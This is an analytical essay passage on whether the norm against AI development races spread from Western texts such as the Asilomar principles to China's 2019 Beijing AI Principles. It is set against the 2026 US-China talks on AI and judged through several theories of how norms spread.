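At the White House on September 24, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) interpreted as continued opposition to guardrails. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of the talks, which proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. Misuse refers to what terrorists or criminals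 do with a finished system, but a developer can cause a disaster even if nobody misuses the system.

The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* reports that they then held their first government-to-government AI dialogue and made it a regular mechanism. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* describes the channel as one for emergencies. It could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, and if officials also used it to share what had failed, each side might learn from the other's mistakes. But officials would use it only after something has gone wrong, and it gives neither country's developers a reason to finish their tests.

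The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

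The agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans is the clearest restraint to come out of the talks. It resembles the Chinese paper of 2021, which called for humans to control AI weapons and be able to suspend them at any time. It limits what armed forces may do with AI, but not how fast anyone builds it. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Bessent says the agreement has "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories need to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle a tariff truce.

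## Whether this was norm diffusion

By late 2026 the Chinese and American governments were talking regularly about AI, but neither had promised to slow its own developers down. It is tempting to conclude that race avoidance spread from Western AI circles to China and then failed to hold. But a norm can only lose its hold on people who once accepted it, so it matters whether the norm spread at all. The claim that it did rests on four premises:

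1. The Chinese texts and the earlier Western ones express the same norm.
2. The Chinese drafters knew the Western texts.
3. Nothing else explains the likeness better.
4. The new holders treated the norm as a reason to act.

The likeness, the drafters' knowledge and the lack of a better explanation would together show that an idea had spread. It spread as a norm only if the premise about action also holds. Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), notes that people can hold an idea privately without it affecting their behaviour, whereas norms are always collective and behavioural. So a researcher in Beijing who read Asilomar's Principle 5 and agreed with it had acquired an idea but not yet a norm.

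### What the texts have in common

The table compares the two Western texts with the main Chinese ones of 2018 and 2019. "Sovereignty" means a demand that countries respect each other's ways of governing AI.

| Text | Race avoidance | Common good | Harmony | Cooperation | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Yes, between teams | Yes | No | Yes, between teams | No |
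| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Yes, late in AGI development | Yes | No | Yes, with other institutions | No |
| Baidu, Tencent and Megvii, 2018–19 | No | Wide access to AI; Tencent also names humanity's interests | Not a principle | Not a principle | No |
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | "Malicious AI race" | Yes | Paired with cooperation | Yes, worldwide | No |
| Draft industry pledge, May 2019 | No | "Human-centeredness" | No | Briefly | No |
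| Ministry committee, June 2019 | No | Yes | Between humans and machines | Yes, across borders | Yes |
| Shanghai guidelines, August 2019 | No | Redistribution of income | No | No | No |

The common good appears in some form in every row. The ministry committee's first principle begins with it, calling for AI to enhance "the common well-being of humanity" in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’*. Race avoidance appears in only one Chinese text. The often-noted resemblance between Chinese and Western AI principles therefore holds for many subjects, but for racing it depends on a single clause, which omits the safety reason in Asilomar's Principle 5.

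### How rare the clause was in the West

Race avoidance was also unusual outside China. Fung and Etienne cite two surveys that people often use as evidence of a worldwide consensus on AI ethics, and neither has a category for it. In 2019 Jobin and colleagues sorted the principles in 84 documents into 11 clusters: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, privacy, doing good, freedom, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity. A year later Fjeld and colleagues found eight themes in 36 influential documents and suggested that these might be the "normative core" of AI ethics. Their themes were privacy, accountability, safety, transparency, fairness, human control, professional responsibility and human values.

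Some of the documents may still have mentioned race avoidance. A researcher sorting principles into the survey's 11 clusters would probably have put Asilomar's Principle 5 under solidarity or avoiding harm, and readers of the survey couldn't have told it was there. The 2018 comparison by Yi Zeng and colleagues has the same problem, because it used ten topics and placed racing under collaboration.

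That decision affected later research. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025), Younas, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, examined the database of more than 100 sets of principles that had grown out of Zeng's comparison. The study found ten themes shared across cultures, including fairness, safety, long-term responsibility and collaboration, but not racing. But Younas used the project's own keywords, which already grouped racing under collaboration. The study also gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether a theme appeared in nearly every document or in a third of them.

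Nobody seems to have directly counted the clauses that warn developers against racing. Zeng's 2018 comparison includes 26 sets of principles from outside China, and only two of them, the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter, are known to have such a clause, or about 8 percent. Even if four others had one that went unnoticed, the share would be only 23 percent. The principles from Google, Microsoft and the European Union's expert group don't include one.

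It is therefore misleading to call race avoidance a "Western norm". It belonged to a small network of people who worried about AGI, many of them connected with the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Oxford or Cambridge. More than a thousand researchers had signed the Asilomar principles, but they signed all 23 together, so their signatures show little about how much any of them cared about Principle 5.

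The known Chinese supporters in 2019 were also few. If the norm spread, it spread between two small groups of experts rather than from one society to another. On this subject, the two groups probably had more in common with each other than with the companies in their own countries. The West had no general standard on racing that Baidu and Tencent could have copied or fallen short of.

### Shared words and different meanings

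Fung and Etienne doubt that agreement on principles shows agreement on ethics. They think people from different moral traditions often differ more in which questions they ask than in how they answer the same question.

Fung and Etienne's best example is privacy, which both the European expert group and the Chinese ministry committee promised to protect. They understand the European principle as protecting people's data from companies and the state, and the Chinese one as protecting it only from companies and malicious outsiders, while the state keeps full access. They find a similar difference over inclusion. The European group was concerned with people who might face discrimination because of their gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese committee was concerned with backward industries and poorer regions. A European inspector checking whether an AI service was inclusive might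 test it with blind users, while a Chinese inspector might check whether it had reached the western provinces.

A promise about racing could hide a similar difference. Two laboratories in different countries might sign the same promise to cooperate to avoid an AI race. One might think the other broke it by skipping a safety test, while the other thinks its partner broke it first by lobbying for a ban on chip exports. Both could be sincere, and the text would support either reading. Chinese officials later complained much more about exclusion from AI than about haste, so a misunderstanding of this kind is quite likely.

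The objection has limits here. Fung and Etienne compared two documents that don't mention racing, so their findings apply to racing only by analogy. The same word can also have different meanings within one country, or even one document. Asilomar's signers used "race" for careless laboratories in one principle and for weapons in another. People also sometimes express the same thought in different words. When a Chinese vice premier said in 2025 that nobody would feel safe accelerating without good brakes, he came closer to Asilomar's reasoning than the Beijing drafters had, although he used none of its terms.

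### Borrowing and coincidence

There is strong evidence that Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, knew the Western texts. He had read Asilomar's race clause closely enough to classify it, and he had attended a conference where a speaker discussed racing. But many people knew the Asilomar principles by 2018, and few of them wrote a race clause. Google's staff and Europe's experts could read the principles as easily as Zeng could. Something else must explain why he, or somebody working with him, included such a clause.

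The share of race warnings that were borrowed depends on how many drafters would have thought of one themselves. In an example with invented numbers, 100 drafters have read the Asilomar principles and each writes one text, and 20 of them borrow the warning about racing. If 5 percent of the other 80 think of such a warning themselves, 24 texts contain one, and 83 percent of those warnings are borrowed. If half of the other 80 do, 60 texts contain one, and only a third of the warnings are borrowed.

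An ordinary drafter seems unlikely to have written such a clause without borrowing it, because so few codes had one. Zeng was probably more likely to, since he already taught about catastrophic risks and could read about an AI race in the newspapers. The clause's rarity is therefore weaker evidence of borrowing in his case.

Language also affects what outsiders notice. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) described an imbalance in which few foreigners knew the Chinese statements. That makes it more likely that ideas travelled towards China than away from it, but it also means that an English-speaking commentator looking for a precedent for a Chinese clause will tend to find Western ones. A Chinese engineer could have warned about an AI race in a trade magazine in 2016 without anyone in the English-language debate hearing of it.

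A clearer case of borrowing happened at about the same time. MERICS notes that China, as a G20 member, accepted the group's non-binding AI principles, which the G20 had drawn from the OECD's. The Beijing race clause, by contrast, has no acknowledged source, and no government signed it.

### The norm life cycle

Theories of how norms spread make different predictions about who would adopt race avoidance and what would happen next. In their 1998 article, Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms emerge through the efforts of "norm entrepreneurs", people who persuade others that some practice is wrong. One example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross, which persuaded armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Norm entrepreneurs usually need an organisation to work through, and they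 have to describe the problem in a way that convinces their audience.

Once roughly a third of states accept a norm, others tend to follow much faster. Twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. By this stage, governments often adopt the norm less because the argument persuades them than because they want other states to see them as legitimate, they want to conform, or their leaders want to think well of themselves.

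Race avoidance fits the account of norm emergence fairly well. The Future of Life Institute organised the conferences, Brian Tse translated and lectured, and BAAI gave Zeng an institution to publish from. Nothing like a cascade followed. The Chinese texts of the next three months did not include the clause, and no government had adopted it.

Finnemore and Sikkink also argue that some supporters matter much more than others. They call a state "critical" if the norm would fail in its purpose without that state's support. Britain and France were critical to the campaign against land mines because they produced the mines. In an AI race, the critical parties are the leading laboratories and the American and Chinese governments. A declaration by Chinese universities, research institutes and an industry alliance did not commit any of them.

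The lack of a cascade after seven years does not prove that the norm has failed, since women's suffrage also took a long time to spread. The Beijing clause came with no specific rules, which the theory suggests is one reason for the slow progress. Most norms need such rules before they spread widely, because rules make clear what counts as a violation and how others should respond.

### Localization

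Acharya thinks accounts like this focus too much on the people who send a norm and too little on those who receive it. He takes the idea of localization from historians of Southeast Asia. Rulers there adopted the Hindu notion of a universal sovereign because it strengthened their authority, but they kept older local beliefs about a ruler's innate spiritual energy. In Thailand, people placed Buddhist deities in shrines beside the local spirits they already worshipped.

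Localization, in Acharya's definition, is the active reworking of foreign ideas by local people until the ideas fit local beliefs and practices. Local supporters "graft" the foreign idea onto something their audience already accepts, and "prune" the parts that do not fit. Acharya expects this to happen under four conditions, and the Beijing clause meets them reasonably well:

- Existing beliefs remain strong. Harmony and the "community of common destiny" were both well-established ideas in China.
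- Credible local people propose the change. Zeng was a researcher at a state academy and a member of a ministry's committee, so critics could not easily dismiss him as a mouthpiece for foreigners.
- The foreign idea has something to be grafted onto. The drafters put the warning about a race under the heading "Harmony and Cooperation".
- Borrowing brings local ideas wider recognition. Foreign readers met Zeng's phrase "optimizing symbiosis" in the same sentence as a warning that some of them already knew.

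The pruning is harder to reconcile with Acharya's theory, which requires that local people adjust a norm "without compromising its core attributes". The core of race avoidance is the claim that hurried developers neglect safety, and the Beijing clause omits it. The drafters may have thought this reason too obvious to state. If they did not have it in mind, they adopted a general ideal of international cooperation and attached the word "race" to it.

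Acharya's main cases suggest another obstacle. In the 1990s the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) received two foreign proposals. One was for security cooperation that included outside powers, and ASEAN's members turned it into regular dialogues and a new regional institution. The other would have loosened their rule against interfering in each other's internal affairs, and produced only a few weak measures. A serious norm against racing resembles the second proposal, because it would require countries to examine and criticise each other's laboratories. The Chinese ministry committee insisted on respect for national practices, which is close to ASEAN's rule of non-interference.

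According to Acharya, localization is visible when institutions take on new tasks or create new policy instruments without giving up their original goals. None of the bodies that endorsed the Beijing AI Principles is known to have set up a way for developers to compare safety tests or report a race.

The theory can also fit almost any outcome. A faithful copy would count as acceptance, an altered one as localization, and a missing clause as resistance. Early drafts of the Beijing AI Principles would test it. If a draft contained Asilomar's language about safety standards and the drafters later replaced it with language about harmony, that would be strong evidence for Acharya's account. If the earliest draft already mentioned only harmony and malicious competition, the case for a foreign origin would be much weaker.

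### Imitation and legitimacy

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field become so alike, and identified three processes. Coercive pressure comes from politics and the need for legitimacy. Imitation, which they call "mimetic", is a common response to uncertainty. "Normative" pressure comes from professions, whose members learn similar standards. DiMaggio and Powell saw it as a paradox that organisations make themselves more similar as they try to change.

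All three processes have plausible examples among the Chinese texts. Robin Li's use of the State Council's language fits coercive pressure, since Baidu depends on the government's goodwill. Megvii's European-style headings look like imitation by a young company with little experience of writing ethics codes. AI researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences wherever they work.

Imitation is a good explanation for the Chinese principles on fairness, privacy and transparency, because a drafter who wanted a text to look respectable abroad would include what most respected texts included. The same reasoning counts against imitation as the source of the race clause, since most of those texts had no such clause. A drafter who cared only about appearances could have left the clause out without anyone noticing, and most early reports on the Beijing AI Principles did not mention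 it.

The professional process fits better. Zeng and Tiejun Huang both belonged to a small international circle of researchers who discussed AGI and its dangers, where warnings about racing were more familiar than in the wider industry. This also helps explain why the clause appeared in a text that a scientist drafted and not in any of the companies' principles. It does not explain why the ministry committee, which included both men, published principles without the clause.

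### Diplomatic language and discourse power

The Beijing drafters could also have written their call for global cooperation against a malicious AI race from Chinese sources alone, without reading the Asilomar principles. Chinese diplomats had talked about a shared human future for years before 2019. They had also long opposed arms races, and in 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. "Malicious competition" was probably an everyday phrase in Chinese business.

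This explanation accounts for the clause's global scope and the word "malicious", neither of which is in Asilomar's clause. It does less to explain why the clause was so rare in China. If diplomatic language naturally led to race avoidance, official texts should have been the most likely to include the clause. The ministry committee's principles were more official than the Beijing ones and also invoked the "community of common destiny", yet they do not mention a race, so invoking that community was evidently not enough to produce the clause.

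Zeng's explanation at the release fits either origin. He called AI "a common challenge for all humanity" and told Xinhua that only worldwide coordination could make it beneficial to people and nature. Either an AGI researcher or a diplomat could have said this without mentioning careless developers.

The search for discourse power would explain why people published principles more than where they found the content. Several Chinese organisations were working on such texts in early 2019. The South China Morning Post reported that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence had set up a committee in January, headed by Chen Xiaoping, to draft ethical guidelines. According to MERICS, Tsinghua University founded an institute on the global governance of AI in 2020 to "actively contribute Chinese wisdom". MERICS analysts describe harmony and common destiny as parts of a political project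 to keep the regime stable and promote its interests abroad.

The pursuit of discourse power would explain why BAAI published in English and why the drafters included distinctively Chinese phrases, but not why they chose racing as a subject. A government that wanted influence over AI ethics could have chosen topics that were better known and fitted its own AI plans more comfortably. This motive is also compatible with borrowing, since speakers who want a foreign audience often begin with words that audience already knows.

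In Younas's account, ethical values emerge from encounters between cultures and belong to neither side beforehand, so a value's origin need not be either foreign or local. The Beijing clause does combine two ideas that had been separate, since no earlier text is known to have treated avoiding an AI race as a form of harmony. But for the value to have been created jointly, ideas would have had to travel in both directions, and in 2019 few Western drafters were reading Chinese texts. Younas also doesn't explain what evidence would distinguish a jointly created value from one borrowed and adapted locally.

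Contact with the AGI network probably gave the drafters the subject of the race clause, or at least convinced them that it belonged in a list of AI principles. Much of the clause's wording probably came from Chinese diplomatic and commercial language. Ordinary imitation and common sense explain most of the similarities in the rest of the Beijing AI Principles, without any special role for the Asilomar principles.

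### Whether anyone treated it as a reason to act

How Chinese developers explained any racing would be better evidence of a norm against it than whether they slowed down. People often break norms they accept, and Finnemore and Sikkink separate the existence of a norm from compliance with it, because otherwise nobody could study whether norms change behaviour. The United States kept its land mines in South Korea despite the campaign against them, but it felt obliged to explain why. Finnemore and Sikkink take the explanation as a sign that American officials recognised the emerging norm, since otherwise they would have had nothing to explain.

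By this standard, race avoidance would have had some influence in China if a company had defended shortening a test, or if a researcher had accused a rival of joining a "malicious AI race". No such case is known from the years after the Beijing AI Principles. Baidu's sharing of safety practices for self-driving cars doesn't count, because it began in 2018, the year before the Principles were published.

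Zeng treated the danger as a reason to act, and signed two public calls for restraint in 2023. But he had worried about catastrophic risks before 2019, so his conduct is weak evidence that the norm had gained new supporters. The norm was not secure among its original supporters either, since OpenAI's promise to stop competing was missing from its chief executive's 2026 statement of principles.

The closest thing to an official's explanation comes from the vice premier who spoke about brakes. He also gave an assurance that China would not compete excessively, as an official might if he expected criticism for racing. He may have been thinking of AI safety, but he could equally have been responding to foreign governments, which were accusing China of flooding their markets with cheap exports.
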